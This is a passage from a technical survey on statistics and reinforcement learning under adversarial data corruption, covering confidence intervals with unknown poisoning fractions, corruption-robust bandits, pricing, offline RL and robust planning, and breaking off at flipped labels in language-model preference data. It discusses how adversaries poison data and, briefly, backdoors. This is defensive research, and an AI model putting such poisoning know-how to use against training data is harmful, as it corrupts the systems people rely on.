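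The results are worse for data with heavier tails. In a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall by the same factor with every unit of distance, moving the centre by r multiplies the far tail by e^r, however far out we look. With a scale of 1, 5% poison can completely hide a shift of up to 0.051. No number of clean samples would reveal the shift, so the interval's length never shrinks to zero. The same is true of Student's t distributions, whose tails are heavier still. By contrast, for data spread evenly over a range of known width, the interval's length is of order 1/n + α, because the sharp edges make even a small shift visible.

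The simplest binomial data, a single yes or no for each record, have no tails to examine. If 30% of the records are yes and up to 5% may be poisoned, the true rate could be anywhere from 26.3% to 31.6%, even with an infinite sample.

When α is unknown, not knowing the variance also makes the interval much longer. Luo and Gao prove that if the user knows the standard deviation of Gaussian data only to within a factor of two, no valid interval can be shorter than some fixed multiple of it, whatever the sample size. A Gaussian that is 1% narrower has thinner tails, so its centre can shift without putting too many samples in either tail. But a user who knows α to within a factor of two can achieve the short interval without knowing the variance. As in the example with the 0s and 21s, the data cannot determine both α and the variance.

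### Which restrictions on the adversary reduce the cost

The length also depends on what the user can rule out about the adversary. The table gives the order of the length when the data are in fact clean, and its value in standard deviations for a million samples, ignoring constants.

| What the adversary may do | Order of the length | With a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Add and remove samples | Constant | Does not shrink |
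| Add any samples, variance unknown | Constant | Does not shrink |
| Add any samples, variance known | 1/√log n | 0.27 |
| Shift values before measurement, variance unknown | n^(−1/8) | 0.18 |
| Shift values before measurement, variance known | n^(−1/4) | 0.03 |
| Corrupt only the noise in a linear model | 1/√n | 0.001 |

The tail count works only because the adversary cannot delete samples. An adversary who can also do that could remove the extra 420 samples below −3. By moving 5% of the probability, they can turn a Gaussian with mean 0 into an exact copy of one with mean 0.125, and Luo and Gao show that the interval then has a constant length. The difference between insertion and replacement therefore matters a great deal for the interval, even though the best error for a point estimate usually has the same order under both.

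An adversary who acts before the samples are measured is a more favourable case. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes that an unknown fraction of the samples have the wrong underlying value, but that every measurement adds Gaussian noise from the same distribution. One of its examples is a sequencing experiment in which a few cells of another type get into the sample, but the laboratory sequences each cell correctly.

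The noise limits how precisely the adversary can shape the poison. To make a Gaussian centred on r look exactly like one centred on 0, the 5% of poison would have to be distributed as 20 times the Gaussian at 0 minus 19 times the Gaussian at r. An adversary who controls the final values can come very close to this. But if the adversary has to choose values before the noise is added, the same formula requires a negative probability at r, which is impossible.

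Wang and colleagues build their interval on this. For each candidate mean, they assume that half of the data come from a Gaussian centred there, subtract it, and check whether the remainder could be a probability distribution after removing the noise. They keep the candidates that pass. With a known variance, the interval's length is of order n^(−1/4) on clean data. At α = 1% and a million samples, the length is about 0.07, against 0.005 for someone who knows α. With an unknown variance, no interval can be shorter than order n^(−1/8), and their method achieves this on clean data if β is at most one third. For larger β, the lower bound gets worse.

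The user has to decide on this restriction before analysing the data. Wang and colleagues show that an interval valid against every kind of added poison cannot also achieve the shorter length when the poison happens to be the milder kind. The decision therefore has to depend on how the data were produced. The restriction would be hard to justify for web text, where an attacker writes the finished document and no noise is added afterwards.

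In regression, one restriction on the adversary removes the penalty for not knowing α. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, assume that the adversary corrupts only the noise in the outcomes, independently of the inputs. The confidence interval for a single coefficient then has length of order 1/((1 − α)√n), the same as when α is known. For a million outcomes, half of them corrupted, this expression equals 0.002.

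Xie and colleagues first remove the effect of the other inputs. For each possible value of the coefficient, they then compute the residuals, smoothly cap the large ones, multiply each by its input and average the products. At the correct value, the residuals consist only of noise. The noise is independent of the inputs, which they assume are symmetric around zero, so positive and negative products cancel on average, whatever the adversary has done to the noise. The interval contains every value for which the average is within a margin of zero that is of order 1/√n and does not depend on α. The proof also requires the square of the number of inputs to be small compared with n(1 − α)⁴.

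The independence assumption is reasonable for faults such as a recording device that fails at random. It does not hold for Flip, which picks the records where it can change the outcome most, and it would not hold for a backdoor, where the attacker chooses the input and the response to go together. If the adversary can corrupt the inputs as well as the outcomes, even the best point estimate has an error of at least order α.

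When the data have many dimensions and an adversary may add anything, not knowing the poisoning fraction α still makes the confidence region wider, and computation becomes an obstacle too. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, look for a region that contains the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian for every α up to 5%. The smallest possible diameter is of order 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/α), compared with √(d/n) + α when α is known. For clean data with n = 1,000,000 samples and d = 100 dimensions, these expressions are about 0.33 and 0.01.

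Their optimal region comes from applying the one-dimensional method in every direction at once, which takes time exponential in d. They also give evidence that no fast method could do as well, at least among algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as many common methods do. To reach a diameter of 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or a number of samples that grows roughly as d^m. If we ignore the constants in the exponent, the sample requirement in 100 dimensions is 10⁸ for a diameter of 0.5 and 10³² for a diameter of 0.25.

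Diakonikolas and colleagues contrast this with estimating the mean itself, which a fast algorithm can do with an error of order √(d/n) + α without knowing α.

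## Reinforcement learning when feedback is corrupted during training

The grid procedure runs one method at several assumed fractions on the same data. A reinforcement learner can't do this, because its choices determine which data it collects. If a few false rewards make a good action look bad, the learner stops choosing that action and never collects the rewards that would correct the mistake. It therefore has to allow for corruption while it is still learning, so the user sets an assumed budget, B, for the total corruption it should withstand. As with an assumed fraction, the guarantees hold only if B is at least the true budget, C.

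### Adding the assumed budget to the bonus

Many reinforcement learning algorithms are optimistic. The learner scores each action by adding a bonus to its average reward so far, then picks the action with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the action more often, but it is large enough that the score is almost certainly no lower than the action's true value, so a good action with a few unlucky results gets more chances.

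A small amount of corruption can defeat a learner that chooses the action with the highest average observed reward plus an exploration bonus. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.6 and another has 0.5, there are T = 1,000,000 rounds, and the bonus is √(2 ln T/N), a common choice, where N is the number of times the learner has tried the action. An adversary changes the better action's reward to 0 whenever the learner tries it. After about 110 tries, that action's average is 0 and its bonus is just below 0.5, so the other action looks better and the learner never goes back. About 110 false rewards therefore reduce the learner's expected reward by 0.1 per round for almost all of the million rounds, or nearly 100,000 in total.

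If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at most B of the N rewards are false, the false ones can shift the average by at most B/N. Adding B/N to the bonus therefore makes the total a safe upper estimate again. With B = 1,000, the 110 false rewards can no longer push the better action's total below 0.6, so the learner keeps trying it.

Lykouris and colleagues give a version for episodes with several states. For each action in each state, the bonus is the smaller of H and

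2H√(2 ln(64SAHT²/δ)/N) + BH²/N

H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, T the total number of steps, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. N is the number of times the learner has taken a given action in a given state. The first term covers error from chance, and the second covers error from corruption. Here B is a number of corrupted episodes. The second term contains H² because one corrupted episode can include up to H visits to the same state and action, and each visit can distort the estimate by up to H, the most reward an episode can bring.

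The larger bonus also makes the learner persist with bad actions. In the example with two actions, the added term keeps the worse action's total above 0.6 until B/N falls below 0.1. With B = 1,000, this takes 10,000 tries, each losing 0.1 in reward, for a total loss of 1,000. If the worse action were only 0.01 worse, it would take 100,000 tries, each losing 0.01, for the same total. So each bad action loses about B in total reward, regardless of how much worse it is than the best action.

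The regret bound has the same form. Leaving out constants and a factor that depends on H, it is

√(SAT) + S²A ln T + B·SA ln T

if C is at most B. Lykouris and colleagues point out that setting B to √(T/(SA)) keeps the regret at the order of √(SAT), which is what a learner would face in the worst case without any corruption. With ten states, ten actions and a million steps, this protects against 100 corrupted episodes.

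This choice has a drawback when the best actions are clearly better than the rest. A learner can then achieve regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, but it must keep B at or below about ln T. For a million steps, that is 14 episodes instead of 100.

### Choosing a budget for a million rounds

In many applications the learner rarely sees the same action twice. For example, a website may choose among new advertisements every day. The linear contextual bandit handles this by describing each action with d numbers, called features, and assuming that the average reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner estimates the weights, so it can use a click on one advertisement to help estimate the rewards of others.

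Without repeated visits, there is no visit count N to divide the corruption budget C by. Earlier algorithms widened the learner's margin of error by the whole budget, giving regret of order d√T + dC√T. With a million rounds and C = 1,000, the second term is at least a million, so the guarantee is worthless. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) instead gives less weight to a reward when the learner knows little about the kind of action that produced it. Such rewards would otherwise move the estimate most, so the weighting limits the damage from each unit of corruption.

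If the user knows C and sets B to match, the regret is of order d(√T + C), ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this order, and *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) still treats it as optimal. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023) extended the weighting to rewards that are not linear in the features in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. If the user knows C, their regret also adds a corruption term to a √T term instead of multiplying the two.

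If the user doesn't know C, the regret is of order d(√T + B) when C is at most B. When C is larger, He and colleagues guarantee only regret of order T, which any learner achieves. The table shows these bounds for a million rounds and five features, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Assumed budget | True budget 0 | True budget 1,000 | True budget 2,000 | True budget 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
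| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No useful guarantee | No useful guarantee |
| 2,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | No useful guarantee |
| 100,000 | 505,000 | 505,000 | 505,000 | 505,000 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret cannot exceed 1,000,000. A user who assumes a corruption budget of 1,000 risks about 1% of that. A user who assumes 100,000 is guaranteed to lose no more than about half, which is a poor guarantee if no feedback is corrupted. But if the true budget is 2,000, the first user no longer has a sublinear regret guarantee, so the average loss per round may never shrink.

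A sensible default is B = √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. Regret can be of order d√T even on clean data, so this budget only about doubles the bound. But it covers only a small share of the rounds. If each corrupted round uses one unit of the budget, it covers 0.1% of a million rounds, or 0.01% of 100 million, where √T is 10,000.

If an adversary corrupts a fixed 1% of rounds, the total corruption C exceeds √T after 10,000 rounds. The default is better suited to an attack of limited total size than to a source that is always somewhat unreliable. If a fixed fraction α of rounds is corrupt, C equals αT, and the regret bound grows by about dα per round even when C is known.

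### Running several assumed budgets at once

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a single budget. Their algorithm, COBE, runs several learners with different assumed budgets and drops those whose results are inconsistent with their guarantees. For a million rounds it works roughly as follows:

1. Create learners with assumed budgets of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, up to about a million. The lowest is near √T because a smaller budget would not improve the order of the regret.
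2. In each round, pick one learner at random to choose the action. The first learner gets half of the rounds, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on.
3. Scale up each learner's total reward to estimate what it would have earned by acting in every round.
4. If a learner has fallen further behind one with a higher budget than its allowed regret and chance can explain, drop the learner with the lowest budget and restart the others.

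Suppose the first learner has earned 250,000 in its half of the rounds and the second has earned 150,000 in its quarter. The scaled totals are 500,000 and 600,000. If allowed regret and chance can explain a gap of at most 50,000, the true budget must be above 1,000, so COBE drops the first learner.

Wei and colleagues prove that COBE is very unlikely to drop a learner whose assumed budget is high enough. It may keep a learner whose budget is too low, but only while that learner's rewards stay close to the others'. The reasoning is similar to the grid procedure's, but COBE compares rewards the learners earned by acting, which is impossible with a fixed dataset.

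The random choice in step 2 also reduces the corruption that each cautious learner must handle. If an adversary uses a budget of 2,000 without knowing which learner will act, only about 500 of it falls in the second learner's rounds, so that learner can use an internal budget of about 500, plus a margin for chance. The third learner assumes 4,000 but acts in an eighth of the rounds, so it also needs about 500. Running all the learners increases the regret bound only by logarithmic factors.

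The resulting regret is of order √T + C, ignoring factors for the size of the problem, even though the learner doesn't know C. For a true budget of 2,000, that is about 3,000, almost as good as if the learner had known the budget. When the adversary could corrupt both rewards and transitions between states, earlier algorithms for an unknown budget had regret that either multiplied C by a power of T or included a C² term, which is already a million when C = 1,000.

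A more elaborate version, G-COBE, also learns quickly when one policy is clearly best. Its regret is of order C plus the smaller of √T and 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in average reward between the best and second-best policies. But the constants in the proof are so large that the guarantee is vacuous for a million rounds, where one of them alone exceeds four million.

*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) gives some idea of how using a range of budgets affects performance in practice. It tested a method called Shared-Grid over 80,000 rounds. At the highest total corruption tested, 4,000 (about 14 times √T), corruption increased Shared-Grid's loss by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a method with no protection. However, Shared-Grid also visibly lost performance on clean data. The experiment covered only one problem, and although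 it shows that Shared-Grid is less sensitive to corruption, it doesn't show that the method performs better overall.

### When the adversary sees the action

COBE's guarantee requires that the adversary choose each round's corruption based only on earlier rounds. An adversary who could see which learner was acting could direct the full corruption of 2,000 at the second learner, which is set to withstand little more than 500.

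He et al. prove that no algorithm, including COBE, can adapt to an unknown budget in this way when the adversary sees each action before corrupting its reward. If an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R on clean problems, such an adversary can force regret of order T with a budget of order R/d.

An example with two actions shows why. In the first problem, action *a* has an average reward of 0.5, action *b* has an average reward of 0.3, and there is no corruption. A learner whose regret over a million rounds is at most 2,000 can try *b* no more than 10,000 times on average, because each try adds 0.2 to its regret. In the second problem, *b*'s true average reward is 0.7, but the adversary subtracts 0.4 whenever the learner tries it. The learner sees the same rewards as in the first problem, so it again tries *b* no more than 10,000 times on average. The adversary's changes total at most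 4,000 on average, while the learner loses 0.2 in each of the other 990,000 rounds, or 198,000 in total.

The factor of d appears when there are more actions to explore. If the learner divides its 10,000 tries among nine inferior actions, the adversary can pick the action the learner tries least often, make it the best action in the second problem, and hide it with about a ninth as much corruption.

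Against this adversary, the user must give up some performance on clean problems in advance to gain robustness. Over a million rounds, withstanding a corruption budget of 10,000 instead of 1,000 means accepting clean regret of order 10,000d instead of 1,000d. Setting the assumed budget B to R/d, where R is the regret the user will accept on clean problems, achieves the best possible trade-off up to logarithmic factors, so the user only has to decide how much clean performance to give up.

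The two results are compatible because the weaker adversary needs a far larger budget to do the same damage. An adversary who can't tell when the learner will try *b* has to lower *b*'s reward in every round, which uses a budget of 400,000 instead of 4,000. With that budget, COBE's bound allows regret of about 401,000, well above the learner's actual regret of 198,000. He and colleagues note that running their own algorithm inside COBE gives regret of order d(√T + C) for an unknown budget, if the adversary acts first and C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's reward.

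The protection comes from the learner's random choices. If the learner's actions were predictable, an adversary could work out the next one from the history and would not need to see it.

Some earlier algorithms offered guarantees for an unknown budget against the stronger adversary, but only for small budgets. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) describes one whose regret includes an extra C² term. This term reaches T when C equals √T, so the guarantee does not contradict the lower bound.

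The user has to judge what the source of corruption can observe. He et al. mention click fraud in online advertising as an application. A fraudster normally sees the advertisement before deciding whether to click, so it is safer to assume the stronger adversary, which requires the user to choose a corruption budget. A sensor that fails at random, regardless of what the learner does, fits the weaker model.

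### Clicks and prices

The default of √T also depends on the regret being of order √T on clean data. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) studies rewards such as clicks, where the average is a curved function of the weighted sum of features. The probability of a click changes quickly with the weighted sum when the probability is near 50%, but slowly when it is near 0% or 100%. Corruption can be more harmful near those extremes, because a small error in the reported click rate corresponds to a large error in the weighted sum.

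Their algorithm requires a known budget and allows the adversary to act after seeing both the action and its reward. For single clicks, the regret is of order

d√(sum of slopes) + d²κ + d(1 + κ)C

when C is at least 1. The slopes are those of the curve at the best action in each round, and κ is 1 divided by the slope at the flattest point the learner might encounter.

Suppose there are five features and a million rounds, and the best advertisement always has a 1% chance of a click. The slope there is about 0.0099, so the first term is only about 500, compared with 5,000 for d√T. But κ is at least 101, so each unit of budget adds about 510 to the bound. The best policy would earn 10,000 clicks in total, so an assumed budget of 20 already makes the guarantee worthless, and the usual default of 1,000 is far too high. Kim and colleagues prove only that a corruption term of order dC is unavoidable,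 so a better algorithm might remove most of this increase.

In pricing problems, not knowing C can do much less harm. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) considers a seller who sees d features of each sale, posts a price, and learns only whether the buyer accepted. The most the buyer would pay is a fixed but unknown weighted sum of the features. An adversary can falsify the buyer's answer in up to C rounds.

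If the seller knows C, the regret is of order dC + d² log T. In the simplest version of the method, the seller also learns whether each price was close to the buyer's limit. The seller divides these observations into 2C + 1 sets, so false answers can affect at most C of them, and uses each set to estimate a range for the limit. The seller then posts the (C + 1)th highest of the lower ends, which is safe because most of the sets are unaffected by false answers. Without the extra information, the method needs more sets, since some observations will be wrong even when the answers are honest.

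When C is unknown, the seller can't choose the number of sets. Castiglioni and Stradi's second method keeps only one set and tests it by occasionally posting a price slightly above the predicted limit. If the buyer accepts, the prediction was too low or the answer was false, so the method discards the set and starts collecting again. The tests lose sales, because a buyer will normally reject a price slightly above their limit.

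*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (2026) uses a similar test for a single product without features. The seller always tests the first time it returns to a price, and after s returns it tests with probability 4 ln(T/δ)/s, capped at 1. When δ is 1/T, the expected number of tests at a price is of order log² T. Over a million rounds at the same price, the seller would make about 1,000 tests.

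With d features and T rounds, the regret for an unknown corruption budget C is of order dC + d² log T + d log² T. For five features, a million rounds and C = 100, the known-budget bound is about 850 and the unknown-budget bound about 1,800, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. The difference between the bounds does not grow with C, so at C = 10,000 they are about 50,300 and 51,300.

As with COBE, the adversary must decide whether to attack a round before the seller draws the price, but may choose the false answer afterwards. If the seller knows C, the adversary may see the price before deciding whether to attack.

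Castiglioni and Stradi also prove that a seller who doesn't know C cannot guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T. This holds even for one product without features.

To see why, suppose the buyer's limit is 0.5 and all the answers are honest. A seller who wants low regret must rarely test a price above 0.5, so some long stretch of rounds will contain very few of these tests. Now suppose the limit is really 1. The adversary falsifies the answers before that stretch to make the limit look like 0.5, then attacks randomly chosen rounds within it. With probability greater than 1/T, these attacks cover all the tests in the stretch. The seller then keeps charging at most 0.5 to buyers who would pay 1, and over a long enough stretch the lost revenue exceeds what the supposed guarantee allows.

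## Reinforcement learning from fixed data and for uncertain environments

Offline reinforcement learning is the task of finding a good policy from a fixed dataset, in which each record contains a state, the action someone took, the reward and the next state. A hospital, for example, may want to improve its treatment rules using old patient records because it can't let an algorithm experiment on patients. In many settings like this, the learner can't try an action again if its recorded results look wrong, as it could if it were still collecting data.

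An online learner adds a bonus to actions it knows little about, so that it will try them. An offline learner should instead subtract a penalty from such actions, which researchers call pessimism. If it just picks the action with the highest average reward, it will often pick one with only a few records that happen to be lucky or false.

### A penalty that grows with the assumed fraction

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the adversary inspect the clean records and replace a fraction α of them with anything. The learner describes each combination of state and action by d features, and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. An episode lasts H steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode:

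1. Split the records at random into H groups, one for each step.
2. For the last step, use a robust regression method to predict the reward from the features.
3. Subtract the penalty from each prediction, and keep the result between zero and the most reward the learner could still earn.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the value of the state.
5. Move back one step and repeat, now predicting the reward plus the value of the next state.

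With a finite number of states and actions, the penalty for a state-action pair is roughly H√(β/(ν + β)), where ν is the pair's share of the records. This leaves out constants, the allowance for chance and a factor that depends on d. At β = 1%, the penalty is about 0.2H for a pair with 25% of the records and 0.7H for one with 1%. Raising β to 4% nearly doubles the penalty for the more common pair, to 0.37H.

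The square root comes from the regression method, which keeps the average squared error over all the data to the order of β. All of that error may fall on a small share ν of the records, where the squared error can be as large as β/ν and the error as large as √(β/ν).

In the same terms, the online bonus of Lykouris and colleagues is about Hβ/ν. It is smaller than the square-root penalty for common actions (0.04H instead of 0.2H when β is 1% and ν is 25%). But for an action with 0.1% of the records, it is 10H, ten times the maximum reward in an episode. Zhang and colleagues compared the bonus and the penalty in a simulation with a million records and 1% corruption. The bonus was close to the worst possible damage when the data covered every direction well, but it grew rapidly as one direction became rare. The penalty was looser at first but stayed bounded.

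If β is at least α and the dataset is large, the learner falls short of any comparison policy by at most the order of H²d√(κβ), where κ measures how poorly the data cover that policy. For a finite problem, κ is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action and how often that action appears in the data. If a policy takes an action 10% of the time and that action makes up 1% of the records, κ is at least 10. Because the bound holds for any comparison policy, the learner can still do nearly as well as a decent policy that the data cover well, even when they hardly cover the optimal one.

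### Why rare actions are the weak point

No offline method can guarantee a loss below the order of dHα, even with unlimited data. Suppose there are 20 combinations of state and action and α is 1%. At least one combination has at most 5% of the records. An adversary who concentrates on it can falsify a fifth of its records and move its average reward by 0.2.

If the rare action's average reward appears to be 0.6 per step, its true average could be 0.4. If another action's average reward is 0.5, the learner can't tell which action is better, and the wrong choice reduces the reward by 0.1 in every step where the choice matters. With 100 combinations, the adversary could falsify every record of the rarest one.

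This is much worse than estimating the mean of a Gaussian, where the error from corruption doesn't grow with the number of dimensions because every sample carries information about the whole mean. In reinforcement learning, each combination of state and action is a separate estimation problem with its own small dataset, and the adversary can attack the smallest. Zhang and colleagues show that the lower bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner could choose beforehand how often to sample each action.

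### Why an offline learner must be told

The penalty requires a value for β, and the methods that avoid choosing one elsewhere do not carry over. Consider a dataset with 1,000 records of two actions, or arms. Arm 1 has 100 records, all with a reward of 1. Arm 2 has 900 records with an average reward of 0.5. There are at least two ways to explain this:

- The data are clean, and arm 1 always pays 1.
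- Arm 1 always pays 0, and an adversary with 10% of the data falsified all 100 of its records.

Choosing arm 1 loses 0.5 per round if the records are false, and choosing arm 2 loses 0.5 if they are genuine. A learner that picks at random loses 0.25 on average in either case. More data of the same kind would not help, because in a dataset ten times as large, arm 1 would have 1,000 records and the adversary could falsify all of them.

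A learner that does well on clean data must choose arm 1, because the data could be clean, and it loses 0.5 if they are not. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any learner whose loss on clean data shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. For every α up to one half, there is a corrupted problem in which such a learner loses at least 0.5 with probability at least 1/4. (The probability is below 1 because the number of arm 1 records varies by chance, and the adversary may not be able to falsify all of them.) The theorem holds even if the learner knows exactly how large an attack would be and is unsure only whether one took place.

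A learner that knows β can compare worst cases. If at most k records are false, arm 1's average could be as low as 1 − k/100, and arm 2's as low as 0.5 − k/900. Arm 1 has the better worst case up to k = 56, and arm 2 from k = 57. Raising the assumed corruption from 5% to 6% therefore switches the user's choice from arm 1 to arm 2, even though the data are the same.

This is consistent with the grid procedure's guarantee that its estimate for arm 1 has an error of at most 3f(α). When an adversary can falsify every record of arm 1, f(α) is as large as the whole range of possible rewards, so the guarantee doesn't narrow down arm 1's reward. Knowing α lets the learner avoid arm 1 and use arm 2, which has plenty of records, but it doesn't improve the estimate for arm 1.

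A learner that can still collect data has an easier task, as the methods for an unknown corruption budget show. If it tries each of two arms half the time, corrupting 10% of all results can affect at most a fifth of arm 1's results. If arm 1's true reward is always 0, its observed average reward would be at most 0.2.

A fixed dataset that already covers both arms evenly has the same advantage. More generally, Zhang and colleagues require the data to cover every direction in feature space by at least ξ. Their algorithm then needs no penalty, and the loss from corruption is at most of order H³α/ξ if the reward noise is moderate. The algorithm uses neither α nor ξ, provided that its regression method doesn't require an assumed α. This rules out methods such as Trim.

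Coverage also has to be large compared with α. Both arms appear in the example, but arm 1 accounts for only 10% of the records, and the adversary can falsify at least that many. Since ξ can be at most 1/d, even perfectly uniform coverage gives no useful guarantee with 100 features and 1% corruption.

### Smaller losses, but still an assumed amount

Later work has reduced the loss without removing the need to choose β. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) use a corruption budget C, summed over n episodes. The corruption term in their bound is proportional to C/n rather than its square root, so at C/n = 1% it is 0.01 instead of 0.1, before other factors. For linear problems with well-explored data, the term is of order dC/n, which no method can improve on.

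The algorithm adapts the weighting that He and colleagues introduced for online learning, which gives less influence to a record that few others resemble. An online learner can set each record's weight when the record arrives. In a fixed dataset, every weight depends on all the others, so the algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates them until none changes by much.

The theory requires the user to know C, but in the experiments Ye and colleagues tune the strength of the weighting. They also suggest a default. Like the online default of √T, it keeps the loss at the same order as on clean data if C is at most about √n.

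They tested the method on three simulated robots, with random and adversarial changes to the rewards or to the robots' movements. Its average score was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same algorithm with equal weights. The protection was far from complete, since one robot scored about 7,300 when the changes to its rewards were random but only 1,017 when they were adversarial. Tuning is also harder outside a simulator, because a user with only the corrupted records has no clean environment in which to compare settings. The paper lists how to handle an unknown C as an open problem.

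Pessimism can also be excessive for reasons other than a high β. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with more features than records, where only s of the features matter and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that sets a separate penalty for each state and action must allow for the worst set of features every time, and the total penalty can make the guarantee worthless.

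They solve this by fixing a policy first and then finding the lowest total value it could have, given the data. This takes one worst case for the whole policy instead of one for each action. The user still sets how far the values may depart from the data, and this limit depends on β. The loss is of order H³√(κsα) with a regression method that is too slow for most uses. With a fast method, √α becomes the fourth root of α, which at α = 1% is 0.32 instead of 0.1.

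### Planning for transitions an adversary may control

Even a policy trained on perfect data may be deployed in an environment that differs from the one it was trained in. For example, a robot trained in a simulator that models floors as dry may slip on wet ones. Robust planning handles this by choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance over a set of possible environments, and β can determine how large that set is.

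*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) applies Huber's contamination model to transitions. The next state follows the nominal model, such as the simulator, with probability 1 − β, and an adversary chooses it with probability β. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the contamination model for random disturbances and outliers as well as deliberate attacks.

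Let V(s′) be the value of the next state, meaning the total reward the learner expects from there on. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. When the adversary is in control, the worst it can do is move the learner to the state with the lowest value. The value of taking action a in state s is therefore

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ[(1 − β) × (average of V(s′) under the nominal model) + β × (lowest V of any state)]

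The learner doesn't need to know the nominal probabilities. After each transition it observes, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ(1 − β)V(s′) + γβ min V. Wang and Zou derive this update for costs, so their worst state has the highest value instead of the lowest. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct robust values with no more data than standard Q-learning needs, up to a constant factor. The algorithm takes β as known.

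The update greatly shortens the period over which the learner plans. The lowest value adds the same constant to every action's value, so it doesn't affect which action the learner chooses. The learner is therefore solving an ordinary planning problem with a discount factor of γ(1 − β) instead of γ. The effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter, is then 1/(1 − γ(1 − β)).

The table uses γ = 0.99. The last column gives the present value of a reward of 2 that arrives after 20 steps, for comparison with a reward of 1 now.

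| β | Discount factor for planning | Effective horizon | Present value of 2 after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.64 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 50 steps | 1.34 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 17 steps | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 9 steps | 0.20 |

The learner still waits for the larger reward at β = 1% but takes the smaller one at 5%. The horizon can't exceed 1/β, however close γ is to 1, so assuming even β = 1% rules out plans that depend on rewards several hundred steps away.

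The result also shows a weakness in the model. The adversary can move the learner to the worst state from anywhere, so the robust policy has no extra reason to keep away from a cliff and only becomes more short-sighted. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead lets the adversary move the learner only to neighbouring states. The worst outcome then depends on where the learner is, which gives it a reason to avoid the edge.

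A different kind of adversary can also make the same β more harmful. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 5%, and otherwise to a state worth 0, the lowest value. Under Huber's model with β = 5%, the action's average next value falls from 5 to 4.75, because the adversary takes control equally often whatever the outcome would have been. If the adversary can instead move any 5% of the probability, it can take all of it from the good outcome and reduce the average to 0.

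Wang and Zou trained policies in small control problems where some transitions went to a random state, then tested them without the disturbance. Robust Q-learning generally earned much more reward than standard Q-learning, and its advantage grew as the disturbance and β increased. In a simulated taxi problem, it also earned more than a method that trains the learner against an adversary when both were tested in an environment that sometimes moved the taxi to the worst state.

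These results support planning with a suitable β, but they don't show how to choose it. The training data come from the nominal environment, so they contain no information about how often the real environment will differ from it. Running the planner at several values of β and comparing the answers can't supply that information. In *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user still sets β in advance.

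### When the adversary replaces the action

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), the adversary controls the learner's action instead of the next state. With probability β, the adversary's action replaces the learner's. This is a special case of robust planning in which the adversary can cause only what some available action could cause.

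Keeping away from a drop makes sense when wrong actions are likely enough. Suppose that a robot can either walk 20 steps beside a drop or take a detour, and that each step beside the drop has a probability β of a wrong action that would send it over. The chance of falling is about 18% at β = 1% and about 2% at β = 0.1%. If the penalty is 100 for a fall and 10 for a detour, the detour is worthwhile only at the higher rate.

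Tessler and colleagues also consider an adversary who always interferes, but only slightly. The robot then performs a mixture of the two actions, with weight 1 − β on its own and β on the adversary's. Occasional replacement resembles a sudden push, while the constant mixture resembles a steady force, such as extra weight. The best policy never needs to be random under occasional replacement, but it may need to be under the mixture.

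They trained simulated robots against both adversaries and report that the resulting policies coped better with sudden disturbances and changes in mass. To their surprise, the policies also performed better without any disturbance. They suggest that the adversary acts as regularisation, stopping the policy from relying too heavily on details of the training environment. So a positive β doesn't always reduce performance under normal conditions, at least in simulated robotics, but this result doesn't indicate how high β can go before the policy becomes too cautious. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) keeps the same adversary and treats the rate as an upper limit on how often the adversary takes control.

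### Flipped labels in preference data

Human preference data is another fixed dataset that developers often use to train language models. Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response someone preferred. Some labels may be reversed, by mistake or on purpose.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model on these labels without first building a separate model of the reward. For each pair, it computes a margin h:

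h = τ[ln(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]

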